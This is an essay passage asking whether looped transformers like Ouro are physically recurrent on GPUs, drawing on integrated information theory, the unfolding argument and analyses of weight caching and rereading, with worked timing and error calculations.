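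The memory cells that hold the state are the least promising candidate for the components whose reuse makes a model recurrent. Software can write the toy's four results to the same address, each overwriting the last, or give each its own address. It can do either with an ordinary transformer too, since the hidden state is usually the same size after every layer. On this view, then, changing how the software allocates memory could change whether the same model is recurrent. Measuring the buffers can show which allocation a program uses, but not whether the model is looped.

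### Is the choice arbitrary?

A critic will object that we chose the weight cells as the relevant components only because they gave the answer we wanted. The word "component" applies equally well to the multipliers. It also applies to the whole card and its power supply, both of which are used in every pass.

The best reply is to choose the part that, if altered, would change every pass. Suppose we change the looped toy's stored 1 to 1.1. Each pass now adds an error of 0.1 and halves the errors from earlier passes, so after four passes the state is 2.0625 instead of 1.875. In the untied toy, the same change to the first unit's constant gives 1.8875, because the error is added once and then halved by each later unit. With more passes, the looped toy's error approaches $0.1/(1 - 0.5) = 0.2$, while the untied toy's error approaches zero.

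But this reply is too broad, because a broken multiplier could also affect every pass, and a failing power supply would. We should also require that the alteration change the same term of $f$ on every pass, and that the corresponding alteration in an ordinary transformer change only one layer. A changed weight meets both requirements, but a broken multiplier doesn't, because it can damage any layer, in any model, whose computation uses it.

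We would reason similarly about a brain, so this addition isn't just a way to rescue the preferred answer. Weakening one synapse in a feedback circuit changes every pass of the signal around the circuit. Cutting off the brain's oxygen also changes every pass, but nobody would conclude that the blood supply is the recurrent part.

Engineers deliberately alter a looped model's weights when they quantize it, rounding them to fewer bits to save memory. Li (2026) quantized Huginn in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*. Each pass through Huginn's core begins with an adapter, a matrix that merges the previous state with the opening layers' output. When Li rounded only the adapter to 4 bits, the model's top prediction matched the original's at 10.5% of token positions. Rounding the core's 16 other matrices left 87.9% agreement. Those matrices compute corrections that the model adds to the state, so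 much of the state bypasses them, but all of it passes through the adapter.

Li also tested how much of the lost agreement came from feedback, in which the adapter works on a state that already contains errors from earlier passes. When Li removed those errors before each use of the rounded adapter, agreement rose from 10.4% to 69.2%, so feedback accounted for about two thirds of the loss.

Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) directly compared shared and separate weights in *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, using a small Sudoku solver that runs some of its layers 336 times per puzzle. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cut the solver's accuracy from 84.1% to 78.5%. A version with separate weights for some of the repetitions fell only from 69.8% to 68.9%. Ingolfsson and colleagues argue that rounding errors in different layers need not shift the state in the same direction, whereas a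 reused layer tends to repeat the same shift. The comparison is rough because the second version was less accurate to begin with and still used each weight 48 times.

These experiments show that reuse makes a weight more consequential, but they aren't evidence for the component view over the algorithm view. Rounding Ouro's untied copy by the same rule would change all four instances of each weight identically, so the untied copy would make the same errors as Ouro. The errors in Ingolfsson and colleagues' second version differed only because training had given it different weights. An alteration can distinguish Ouro from its untied copy only if it happens in one physical place. For example, a fault that flips one bit of a stored weight would affect four passes in Ouro and one in the untied copy.

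Weight cells are therefore a defensible choice of component, but choosing them makes recurrence depend on how many copies of the weights are used. Someone could load a full copy of Ouro's weights onto each of two GPUs and run the first two passes on one and the last two on the other. The outputs would be the same, but no weight cell would serve more than two passes of a token. With four GPUs, none would serve more than one, and by this standard the recurrence within a token would be gone. An engineer can accept that, since the four-GPU setup uses four times as much memory for weights. Someone who thinks a system's consciousness depends on its recurrence would find it much harder to accept, because copying a file could then determine whether the system is conscious.

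## The view that recurrence requires physical feedback

People who think recurrence requires physical feedback don't face the problem of copied weights, because they deny that a GPU running Ouro has the right kind of recurrence.

Physical feedback exists when parts of a system affect one another in a cycle. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are an example, since each keeps adjusting to the other's movements. Two people who work alternate shifts and leave each other notes also influence each other, but they are never at work at the same time. On the strictest version of the view, brain areas are like the sofa carriers and the parts of a GPU are like the shift workers.

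### Recurrent processing as a physical fact

Butlin and colleagues based their indicator on an algorithmic reading of Lamme's theory of vision. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, by Chandaria and colleagues, describes a physical reading of the same theory. The paper sorts theories of consciousness into five levels by the kind of description each treats as decisive. Level 1 is outward behaviour, and level 2 is computation, where the algorithm view belongs. Level 3 is "intrinsic causal structure", meaning how a system's physical parts constrain one another. Levels 4 and 5 add the needs of a living body and its coupling with an environment.

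Read at level 3, Lamme's theory is about neurons in higher and lower visual areas that constrain each other at the same time. A feedforward network that reproduces the computation is equivalent at level 2, but it lacks this mutual constraint because influence in it runs only one way. The paper's indicator for "recursivity" requires feedback loops in the algorithm at level 2, but at level 3 it requires simultaneous, reciprocal influence between physical components, so purely sequential feedback does not count. Chandaria and colleagues treat these indicators as evidence for consciousness, not as necessary conditions.

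They conclude that transformers on GPUs do not have this kind of feedback. Attention creates many dependencies between tokens in the algorithm, but the transistors that compute one attention head (one of several attention calculations in a layer) do not constrain the transistors that compute another. A control system activates them in turn and moves data between memory and arithmetic units on a fixed schedule. The same reasoning applies to Ouro, because its second pass only continues that schedule.

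Chandaria and colleagues present this as one of several positions, without favoring it. When they combine the levels, the overall probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and how much credence one gives each level. They warn against treating this range as an empirical estimate.

The physical reading depends heavily on the word "simultaneous", which is hard to take literally because signals between brain areas take time to arrive. If we allow for delays, a GPU also has a causal cycle, since the SMs write $h(1)$ to a buffer whose contents affect what they compute next. By that standard, any processor that read its own results would have physical feedback, whatever program it ran. The view therefore has to mean something like "both parts stay active and keep influencing each other throughout". Brain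 areas plausibly do that, but an activation buffer just stores numbers until a kernel reads them.

Even on this stricter definition, GPUs contain a great deal of physical feedback. A bit of on-chip memory typically consists of two inverters, small circuits that output the opposite of their input, wired in a loop so that each one's output is the other's input. This loop keeps the stored bit stable. The RTX PRO 6000 has about a billion bits in its L2 cache alone. However, these loops work the same way whether the chip is running Ouro or an ordinary transformer, so the physical feedback does not follow the model's loop.

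A GPU may look more integrated if we describe it in units larger than transistors. Chandaria and colleagues suggest checking whether subsystems all read from and write to a shared state, whether interventions on one part spread widely through the rest, and whether cutting important links makes the whole system collapse. A GPU has some of these features. For example, corrupting one SM's output in layer 1 can affect every SM's work in layer 2. People may disagree about whether this is enough for physical integration, but the corruption would spread the same way through an ordinary 96-layer transformer.

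### Cause-effect structure

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, states a version of the physical view mathematically. Its defenders start with features they think every experience has, such as unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that the system's parts must affect one another as a whole that can't be divided without losing something. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory accessibly.

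The calculation begins with a transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of every possible next state from every possible current state. Ideally, researchers would fill it in by putting the system into each state and watching what happened next. The table therefore includes what the system would do in states it may never enter.

For example, take two units, A and B, each either on or off, and suppose each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then A will next be off and B will be on. Now cut the wire from A to B and give B a random signal in its place. B will be right only half the time, so the probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2. In bits, the loss is

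$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1$$

Cutting the wire from B to A causes the same loss, so every way of separating the pair loses something. If B copies A but A takes its state from outside the pair, no wire runs from B to A, so a cut that blocks influence in that direction loses nothing. The pair's integrated information is therefore zero. A feedforward network of any size has zero integrated information for the same reason.

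The full calculation covers causes as well as effects and checks every such cut. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) counts 150 cuts for a system of four units and 1,061 for five. The calculation divides each cut's loss by the number of connections the cut severs and selects the cut with the smallest ratio. The loss from that cut, subject to a cap, is the system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$.

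In IIT, $\varphi_s$ measures how far a set of units forms a single whole. A set with a higher $\varphi_s$ than any competing set is called a complex, and only complexes are candidates for consciousness. A complex's cause-effect structure consists of the causes and effects that its subsets of units specify, together with the overlaps among them. $\Phi$ measures how much structure the complex has. It is the total irreducibility of these causes, effects and overlaps, and IIT identifies it with the quantity of consciousness.

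Feedback is necessary but not sufficient for a high integrated information score. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a seizure, in which neurons across large regions of the brain interact strongly but fall into a few repetitive patterns. According to IIT, this lack of variety lowers integrated information, which explains why people can lose consciousness during seizures.

Integrated information depends on what a system's parts could have done as well as what they did. A silent neuron contributes to the cause-effect structure if it could have fired, but not if it was disabled. A log of every kernel that ran during Ouro's four passes would therefore not be enough to calculate the GPU's integrated information, because it would not show what the circuits would have done in other states.

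### A computer that simulates four units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues used this method to compare a simple system with a computer that simulated it. Both consisted of Boolean units, which are on or off and follow logical rules.

They simulated a system of four units, P, Q, R and S, on a computer with 117 units. Four of the computer's units, in a data register, held the simulated states of P, Q, R and S. Other registers held the program, which was the simulated system's transition table. For four deterministic units, such a table has 16 rows, each giving the next state of all four units for one current state. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, looked up the next state. Buffers held the result until a clock allowed the data register to change.

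The computer needed eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it went through exactly the same sequence of simulated states for as long as it ran. The two systems nevertheless had very different cause-effect structures:

| | Four-unit target | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| Integrated as a whole? | yes | no, $\varphi_s = 0$ |
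| Complexes | one, with high $\Phi$ for its size | 24 small ones, each with $\Phi$ of at most 6 |

This result held across the computer's states. Findlay and colleagues then gave the computer a different target, four units that followed Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells from their neighbours. The new target's cause-effect structure differed substantially from the old one's, but the computer still broke into small, simple complexes. So the computer could share a target's function without sharing its structure, and its own structure stayed much the same when its function changed.

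Loading a new program changes the states of some of the computer's units but not the wiring between them, so one simulated unit can still influence another only through the same registers and multiplexer. Marshall and colleagues call such components bottlenecks and argue that these would keep breaking up the system however large the computer became.

IIT allows larger units and longer time steps when they give a higher $\varphi_s$, but Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails to match its target at these larger grains, partly because its own integrated units do not line up with the simulated ones. The computer's four data units do behave exactly like P, Q, R and S if we look only at every eighth update. But IIT also requires each larger unit to be integrated in its own right, so we can't simply treat a register and the machinery that updates it as one unit.

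The argument depends heavily on this requirement. Without it, we could describe the computer at a scale where it looks just like its target. Similarly, if we looked at Ouro's activation buffer once per pass, we would see each state produce the next. Whether the physical system is recurrent would then depend on which description we were allowed to use.

### From 117 units to a GPU

Findlay and colleagues' result supports a conjecture from Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015). Tononi and Koch suspected that a digital computer simulating a human brain in detail would break into many small complexes with low $\Phi$, because each element in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. They also expected the computer's cause-effect power to be greatest at the fast time scale of its clock.

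That time scale is far too short to contain one pass of a looped model. A GPU's clock typically ticks about two billion times per second. One pass of Ouro takes at least 1.4 milliseconds, or nearly three million ticks, if the weights come from off-chip memory. If the complexes exist at the scale of single ticks, none of them includes a loop that takes millions of ticks.

Under IIT, the loop in a looped model would make no important difference on a GPU. Ouro, its untied copy and an ordinary 96-layer transformer would put different bits in memory, which might slightly change some small complexes, but none of them would turn the chip into one large complex. Writing out Ouro's passes would not matter either. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends IIT, argues more generally that a computer would probably break into parts regardless of its software.

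This conclusion is an extrapolation, since nobody appears to have calculated $\varphi_s$ for a real GPU. Findlay and colleagues' computer has only 117 units, but these have $2^{117}$ possible states, or about $1.7 \times 10^{35}$. Bottlenecks in that computer allowed shortcuts that made the calculation feasible. The RTX PRO 6000 has about 400 million bits in its registers alone. Marshall and colleagues propose sampling states and cuts to estimate $\varphi_s$ for larger systems, but they intend to start with a neuromorphic computer, whose design imitates features of the nervous system. They note that nobody has systematically checked the existing approximations against exact values.

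A GPU also differs from the small computer in ways that could matter. For instance, it has 188 SMs working in parallel instead of one path through a multiplexer. The SMs still exchange data through shared memory, and each fetches and executes stored instructions, so it would be surprising if a GPU were one large complex. But the claim that bottlenecks remain at any size is about scaling up the small computer's design, and nobody has shown that it holds for a GPU's design.

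The physical view can distinguish looped from ordinary models on other hardware. A chip could give each stored layer its own circuit, with the weights built in. An ordinary 96-layer transformer would then need 96 circuits in a row, as would Ouro's untied copy. Ouro itself would need only 24, with wires from the last back to the first. All three chips would have a path that returns each chosen token to the first layer, but only Ouro's would also have physical feedback through its layers. Ouro's passes might still be too sequential for the strict reading of Lamme's theory, and IIT would require a calculation.

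Chandaria and colleagues consider neuromorphic chips more promising than GPUs for this reason. Some neuromorphic chips have no central clock, and their artificial neurons send a signal when they have received enough input from their neighbours. Components called memristors can store a value and process signals in the same place, which would remove the traffic between memory and arithmetic units. On the physical view, moving Ouro to such a chip could make it recurrent without changing its weights.

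### The unfolding argument

The best-known objection to IIT targets this same independence from what a system does. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers test theories of consciousness using what people report or do. If a recurrent system and its feedforward equivalent always behave alike, every such test will give the same result for both, although IIT implies that one may be conscious and the other is not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT and similar theories are either false or scientifically untestable.

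IIT's defenders accept that such equivalents exist, and Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi built one in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). They started with a recurrent system that formed a complex in every state. To make its feedforward equivalent, they unrolled it in space, passing each earlier state down a chain of units, one unit per time step, so the network could use past states without sending anything back. The two systems behaved identically over at least four time steps, with $9^4 = 6{,}561$ possible inputs, but the feedforward one formed no complex.

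*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, compares three systems that could each control a tollbooth by counting eight valid coins and then opening the gate. The systems have the same outputs and the same transitions between overall states, but their cause-effect structures differ. We therefore couldn't determine which structure a system had even from a complete record of the states it passed through.

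One published reply is that the argument assumes too narrow a view of evidence. Negro (2020), in *Phenomenology-first versus third-person approaches in the science of consciousness*, traces the dispute to different starting points. Doerig and colleagues start with what an outside observer can measure, whereas IIT starts with experience as each person knows it. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, similarly object that the argument assumes functionalism or behaviourism. They see no reason to accept that systems that behave the same must be equally conscious if we already know that experience exists apart from any report of it.

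This reply defends the possibility that the two systems differ in consciousness, but it doesn't provide a way to detect the difference. IIT's defenders therefore add that they can test the theory in healthy humans and then extrapolate. Marshall and colleagues cite the perturbational complexity index, which was inspired by IIT's emphasis on both integration and variety. Researchers obtain the index by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring the electrical response. It reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury.

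The index is a success, but it gives limited support to the extrapolation. In a human brain, physical feedback and the processing it makes possible normally occur together, so evidence that one matters is usually also evidence that the other does. Marshall and colleagues allow that evolution may have linked function and experience in humans. To favour physical feedback over the algorithm, we would need a case where one is present without the other, and the unfolding argument is about what we could learn from such a case.

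The algorithm view has a similar problem. The toy's four passes and the formula $0.0625h + 1.875$ always give the same answer, so no behavioural test could show that one was conscious and the other was not. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on more than behaviour needs some other source of evidence. The unfolding argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer algorithmic recurrence to physical feedback, though it does cast doubt on whether experiments can easily decide between them.

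None of this counts against defining recurrence as physical feedback. An engineer can check a circuit diagram for a wire that leads back to an earlier part. The dispute is about whether such feedback matters for consciousness.

### Replacing neurons and wiring up rings

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) criticises the claim that AI on conventional hardware cannot be conscious, no matter what program it runs. He uses variations on a thought experiment in which artificial neurons gradually replace a person's biological ones and do the same job.

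*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) uses a similar case to argue against the view that biology matters for consciousness in itself, apart from any processing it makes possible. In this case, a digital chip replaces a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness and processes information in the same way. The patient behaves as before and still insists on being conscious. If consciousness had faded, nothing in the patient's behaviour could show it.

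Under IIT, whether such a replacement matters depends on its physical causal structure. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are, so artificial neurons that kept the original pattern of physical influence would be harmless. But a chip that simulated the missing neurons with a stored program could change or remove the patient's experience, whether or not the program contained a loop.

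Shanahan also finds a tension in how IIT treats self-knowledge. The theory begins with each person's certainty of their own experience, yet the patient with the simulating chip would express the same certainty in the same words. IIT's defenders can reply that the words come from what the brain does and don't prove experience. That reply is consistent, but it makes a sincere report weak evidence of experience once the hardware has changed. Shanahan thinks we should wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious, and he neither rejects IIT outright nor argues that functionalism must be right.

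Another difficulty is that a system can have a lot of physical feedback while doing almost nothing with it. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) studied rings of at least eight on-off units whose size is not a multiple of three. Each unit takes input from itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. Mayeux proved that every such ring is a complex, and that $\Phi$ when all the units are on grows without limit as the ring gets larger.

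But in that state every unit gets input from three units that are on, an odd number, so it stays on. Left alone, the ring never changes. IIT's defenders can accept this, since they hold that inactive parts count and that even very simple circuits can have a little experience. This is harder to accept for someone who values feedback for what it does in the brain. A large enough ring would never refine anything, yet it would have more $\Phi$ than any given small network that did useful work.

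## Weights are read again on every pass

A GPU normally rereads a looped model's weights from memory on every pass instead of keeping them in its processing units. Someone who thinks of recurrence as one mechanism working repeatedly on its own results might conclude that a GPU running Ouro has no such mechanism, only a series of short-lived copies. Whether that is right depends on which copies the GPU makes, how long they last, and whether an ordinary transformer is any different.

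### Why the weights don't stay

Registers and shared memory lose their contents when a kernel ends, so only the L2 cache can normally keep weights on the chip between kernels.

For a very small model, this is enough. *L2 Cache Control*, part of NVIDIA's programming guide, gives an example in which the host launches one kernel ten times on the same data. The toy block would run in much the same way. Its first launch would read 0.5 and 1 from off-chip memory, and later launches would probably find them in the L2 cache.

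Programmers can make data more likely to stay in the cache by reserving part of it for data that kernels will need again. NVIDIA's example reserves three quarters of the cache, or the hardware's maximum if that is lower. But a reservation helps little when the data are too big for it. NVIDIA describes a 32 KB region of memory with only 16 KB of reserved cache. If the hardware tries to cache the whole region, it keeps only the most recently used 16 KB. A program that repeatedly reads the region from start to finish would then gain nothing, because each half would push out the other before the program needed it again. Caching a random half of the region and leaving it there would save half of the reads from memory.

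Ouro has this problem on a much larger scale, because it reads 2.5 GB of weights in the same order on every pass. Even if a programmer reserved three quarters of the RTX PRO 6000's L2 cache (96 MB) for a fixed portion of those weights, the GPU would still have to read the other 96% or so of the weights from off-chip memory on every pass.

### What four reads cost

Zhou and colleagues put Ouro-1.4B's weight reads at 10.07 GB per decode step, or about 2.5 GB on each of four passes. They calculated this from the bytes the computation needs rather than measuring it with the GPU's counters, but it can't be far off. The L2 cache can save at most 128 MB per pass, so at least 9.5 GB must come from off-chip memory.

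Their timing formula shows what this costs. On their RTX PRO 6000, the best fit to the measured step times had an effective bandwidth of 1.29 TB per second, or 1.29 GB per millisecond, and a fixed time of 6.84 ms. For a single request, leaving out the KV cache, the formula gives

$$t = 6.84 + \frac{10.07}{1.29} \approx 14.6 \text{ ms}$$

If the GPU could read the weights once and use them for all four passes, the traffic would fall to about 2.5 GB:

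$$t = 6.84 + \frac{2.5}{1.29} \approx 8.8 \text{ ms}$$

Both results are calculated from a fit, and the second is for a hypothetical GPU. They suggest that avoiding three of the four reads would make a decode step about 1.7 times as fast, rather than four times, because the fixed time would remain.

We can't determine from the fit how many times the GPU read the weights. The time spent reading weights and the fixed time are both the same at every batch size, so the measurements determine only their sum, 14.6 ms. The split depends on the assumed 10.07 GB of weight traffic. Assuming 2.5 GB, or one read, would have given a fixed time of 12.7 ms and the same predictions. The evidence for four reads is therefore the size of the cache.

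The fit also predates software improvements. After Zhou and colleagues fused their attention kernels and launched fewer kernels, a single request with 8,000 tokens of context took about 12.5 ms per token, including KV cache reads. So the fixed time must have been shorter by then. Weight reads were still a large part of the total, since reading 10.07 GB takes 5.6 ms even at the card's full rated bandwidth.

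Weights account for most of the memory traffic only when the GPU is serving few requests or the texts are short. With eight requests of 8,000 tokens each and an uncompressed cache, keys and values make up 84% of the bytes read in a decode step.

### The untied copy reads just as much

Ouro's untied copy stores about 10 GB of layer weights and reads each weight once per token. Its weight traffic is therefore the same 10.07 GB, and the formula gives the same 14.6 ms. An ordinary transformer with 96 different layers of this size would have the same traffic and calculated time.

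Ouro reads 10.07 GB of weights per token, as much as an ordinary model with about 5 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the volume of weight traffic alone doesn't distinguish the two. *LLM inference speed of light* calculates that Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer with 7.2 billion parameters, reads about 14.2 GB per token. Its weights don't stay in the cache between tokens either. Repeated reading is normal for language models on GPUs, since an ordinary model reads all its weights once per token, while Ouro reads them four times.

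The untied copy does take up 7.5 GB more memory than Ouro. That space could otherwise hold the keys and values of about 9,600 tokens. A log of memory addresses would also show the GPU reading the same 2.5 GB four times per token for Ouro, and 10 GB once per token for the untied copy.

When running Ouro, the GPU reads 2.5 GB of weights before it needs the same one again, compared with 10 GB for the untied copy. A 4 GB cache could therefore hold all of Ouro's weights, but not all of the copy's. The RTX PRO 6000's cache is too small for either, so their memory traffic looks the same. With a much smaller model, the difference would show up on this card.

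### A model that fits in the cache

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. It has 7 million parameters, or about 14 MB at two bytes each. A single two-layer network alternately updates a latent state, which holds working information, and an answer, which is the model's current attempt at a solution (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026).

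TRM's network first updates the latent state six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous latent state. It then updates the answer once. TRM does this three times, which takes 21 runs of the network, and it runs the whole procedure up to 16 times. A full attempt at a puzzle thus uses the same 14 MB of weights 336 times.

TRM's weights would fit into the RTX PRO 6000's L2 cache nine times over. If other data don't displace them, the GPU needs to fetch them from off-chip memory only once. An untied copy of TRM would need 336 sets of weights, or 4.7 GB, and even the first 21 sets would take up 294 MB. These are calculations from sizes, not measurements of cache behaviour:

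| Model | Distinct weights | Fits in 128 MB of L2? | Off-chip weight reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 2.5 GB | no | about 10 GB per token |
| Ouro's untied copy | 10 GB | no | about 10 GB per token |
| TRM | 14 MB | yes | about 14 MB per puzzle |
| TRM's untied copy | 4.7 GB | no | about 4.7 GB per puzzle |

So a looped model can generate less weight traffic than its untied copy, but only when the shared weights fit in the cache and the separate sets don't. The time saved may still be modest. Reading 4.7 GB at full bandwidth takes 2.6 ms, and TRM processes all the cells of a puzzle together, so it uses each fetched weight in many calculations.

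TRM also shows that sharing weights need not reduce accuracy. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used separate networks for the latent state and the answer, the number of parameters doubled, but accuracy on difficult Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 82.4%.

The same program may have to fetch weights from off-chip memory repeatedly on one card but not on another. For example, one matrix in the experiments discussed below takes up 77.8 MB, which is too large for the H100's L2 cache but fits comfortably in the newer B200's.

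### Repeating one block at a time

A model's designer can also make caching easier by changing the order of the passes. Ekbote and colleagues distinguish full-stack looping, which runs all the layers before repeating any, from per-layer looping, which finishes repeating one layer before starting the next. Ouro uses the full-stack order. In the per-layer order, the GPU reuses a layer's weights immediately, before other layers' weights can displace them from the cache.

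In *MobileLLM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran each block (a single transformer layer) twice in a row so that the second run could use weights already on the chip. Their models were designed for phones, whose processors typically have about 20 MB of fast on-chip memory, roughly enough for one block. They report that the second run added only marginally to the time per token.

Liu and colleagues chose to run each block twice in a row because it makes better use of the cache, although running the whole stack twice scored slightly higher. In tests on common-sense questions, a 350-million-parameter model averaged 49.6 without repetition, 50.2 when each block ran twice in a row, and 50.7 when the whole stack ran twice.

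A compiler can't make this change to a finished model, because the two orders compute different functions. For example, we can split the toy block into two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 1. Starting from 10, two passes through both layers give the states 5, 6, 3 and 4. Running each layer twice in a row instead gives 5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

A version of Ouro trained with per-layer looping could be much better suited to the RTX PRO 6000. One layer has about 100 MB of weights, which just fits in the L2 cache, so most of the later reads could stay on the chip. But with 8,000 tokens of context, each run of a layer also reads about 65 MB of keys and values, which together with the weights would overflow the cache.

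### Keeping weights in the processing units

The L2 cache reduces reads from off-chip memory, but the SMs still have to fetch the weights from the cache for every kernel. Avoiding those fetches requires keeping the weights in registers or shared memory, so the kernel must not end between passes.

Long before looped language models became popular, researchers found a way to avoid rereading weights from memory in older recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence, such as a speech recording. *Persistent RNNs* (Diamos, Sengupta et al., 2016) used kernels that kept running over many steps so that the weights could stay on the chip. This was considerably faster than ordinary matrix multiplication when the GPU was processing only a few sequences at once.

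Registers were the best place for the weights because together they were the largest on-chip memory on GPUs of the time. According to Baidu Research's *PRNN*, the software that accompanied the paper, the TitanX card had 6.3 MB of registers, enough for a recurrent layer of about 1,200 units. Such a layer has 1.44 million weights, which take up 5.8 MB at four bytes each. On the RTX PRO 6000, the L2 cache is larger than the registers combined.

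Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weights That Stay*, apply the same idea to a small part of speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model called the drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once. Some drafters compute all their proposals in parallel, so they can't take account of the token chosen for the previous position. A small component called a serial head corrects for this by going through the positions in order.

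At position $k$, the head computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_k = b_k + W u_k$$

Here $b_k$ contains the drafter's original scores, and $u_k$ is a list of 256 numbers that depends on the tokens chosen so far. The matrix $W$ is the same at every position. It has 151,936 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and takes up 77.8 MB at two bytes per weight. The head picks a token using these scores, and its choice determines $u_{k+1}$.

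A serial head isn't a looped transformer, because it has far fewer operations and its loop passes through a choice of token. But it creates the same difficulty for the GPU, since a small changing state repeatedly needs a large set of unchanging weights. The experiments on an H100 are helpful because they separate two things that are easy to confuse, the number of kernels and the number of times the GPU fetches the weights:

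| Version | When the SMs fetch the weights | Time per step, relative to separate kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kernels for each step | every step | 1 |
| One fused kernel for all steps | every step | 0.67 |
| One fused kernel with resident weights | once, at the start | 0.27 |

Qiang and colleagues found that fusing the kernels made each step 1.49 times as fast, and keeping the weights resident made it another 2.53 times as fast. The table's last column follows from these two factors. A single kernel can therefore contain the whole loop and still fetch the weights again on every step. Fusion makes it possible to keep the weights resident, but the programmer also has to arrange where each weight will stay.

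In the resident version, each participating SM keeps a fixed set of rows of $W$ for the whole run. At each step, it calculates the scores for its own rows and finds its best token. The SMs then compare their best tokens through the L2 cache, exchanging only these small results. They all wait until the comparison is complete, then use the winning token to begin the next step.

On-chip space is the main limitation. The H100's registers and shared memory total 65.4 MB, which is less than the size of $W$, and some of that space must hold intermediate results. Qiang and colleagues therefore rounded the weights to one byte each, which halved the matrix to 38.9 MB. With a larger vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the rounded matrix still didn't fit, so the GPU kept part of it on the chip and fetched about 41 MB at every step.

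For a 16-step run with the smaller vocabulary, the resident head was up to 11.6 times as fast as the best existing version in SGLang, a widely used serving program. That speedup also includes the benefit of smaller weights and other changes. With the larger vocabulary, the resident head was 4.4 times as fast for a single request. Throughput for the whole system rose much less, by up to 12.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.6% for one with 8 billion. Before the change, the head accounted for at most about 12% of the 4-billion-parameter model's time.

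Ouro is much too large to keep in one GPU's registers and shared memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has about 72 MB of the two combined, so holding Ouro's 2.5 GB of weights would take at least 35 cards, even with no space set aside for the calculations. TRM's 14 MB would fit on one.

Other chips have far more memory next to their arithmetic units. *Splice-Core* (2026) gives Cerebras's wafer-sized processor and Groq's inference chips as examples of hardware that can keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, spread over many cores or devices. The hidden states are then sent to the cores or devices that hold the weights. Such hardware could do the same for an ordinary transformer, so keeping weights on-chip does not show that a model is looped.

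Looping does affect how many weight reads can be saved within a single token by keeping weights on the chip. An ordinary transformer uses each layer's weights once per token, so keeping them on the chip saves no reads until the next token. Ouro uses each layer's weights four times per token, so keeping them on the chip could save three of the four reads. This potential saving distinguishes Ouro from both its untied copy and an ordinary 96-layer transformer, even on a card that can't achieve it.

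### Is it still the same mechanism?

On the component view, the memory cells that hold the weights were the most defensible choice of component. Fetching a weight leaves it in those cells. On every pass, the GPU reads the weights of Ouro's layer 7 from the same place in off-chip memory, and only the copies in the SMs are new. The component therefore remains in place across passes, although the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

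A critic could object that the copy of a weight in off-chip memory is the wrong one to count as the component, because it only supplies the number to the register, and the register's copy is the one used in the multiplication. A synapse both stores its weight and applies it, so perhaps the component should be whatever does both on a GPU. By that stricter standard, a GPU that fetches its weights again for every pass has no lasting component, but keeping the weights resident between passes would provide one.

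The earlier test for picking out a component, which was to alter it and see whether every pass changes, helps here. Suppose the toy's constant changes from 1 to 1.1 by accident, either in off-chip memory or in the copy that an SM is using. Leaving the L2 cache aside, the results after four passes are:

| What changes, and when | Fetched on every pass | Resident after the first fetch |
|---|---|---|
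| The off-chip original, before the run | 2.0625 | 2.0625 |
| The off-chip original, after the first fetch | 2.05 | 1.875 |
| The SM's copy, just before the first pass uses it | 1.8875 | 2.0625 |

The correct result is 1.875. When the GPU fetches the constant on every pass, an error in the SM's copy affects only the first pass directly, as it would in the untied toy, while an error in the off-chip original affects every pass that reads it. When the constant stays resident in the SM, an error in the SM's copy affects all four passes, and a change to the original after the first fetch has no effect until the GPU loads the constant again.

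Both versions therefore have a single place where one change can alter all the remaining passes. That place is in off-chip memory when the weights are fetched on every pass, and in the SM when they stay resident. Residency changes which physical cells serve as the shared component, but the passes share one component either way.

The stricter version is coherent and could suit an engineer interested in how far data travel, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks recurrence matters for some deeper reason. Even in the resident kernels of Qiang and colleagues, some weights stay in shared memory, and the SM copies them into registers at every step. Only the weights that stay in registers would pass the stricter test. The fastest arrangements kept roughly 55 to 67% of the weights there, so a tuning decision about speed would determine how much of the head counted as recurrent.

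If we relaxed the test to accept any copy that stays on the chip, including one in the L2 cache, the 77.8 MB matrix could be a lasting component on a B200 but not on an H100. NVIDIA's cache settings also let the hardware retain a randomly selected part of a region, so part of a model would be recurrent by chance.

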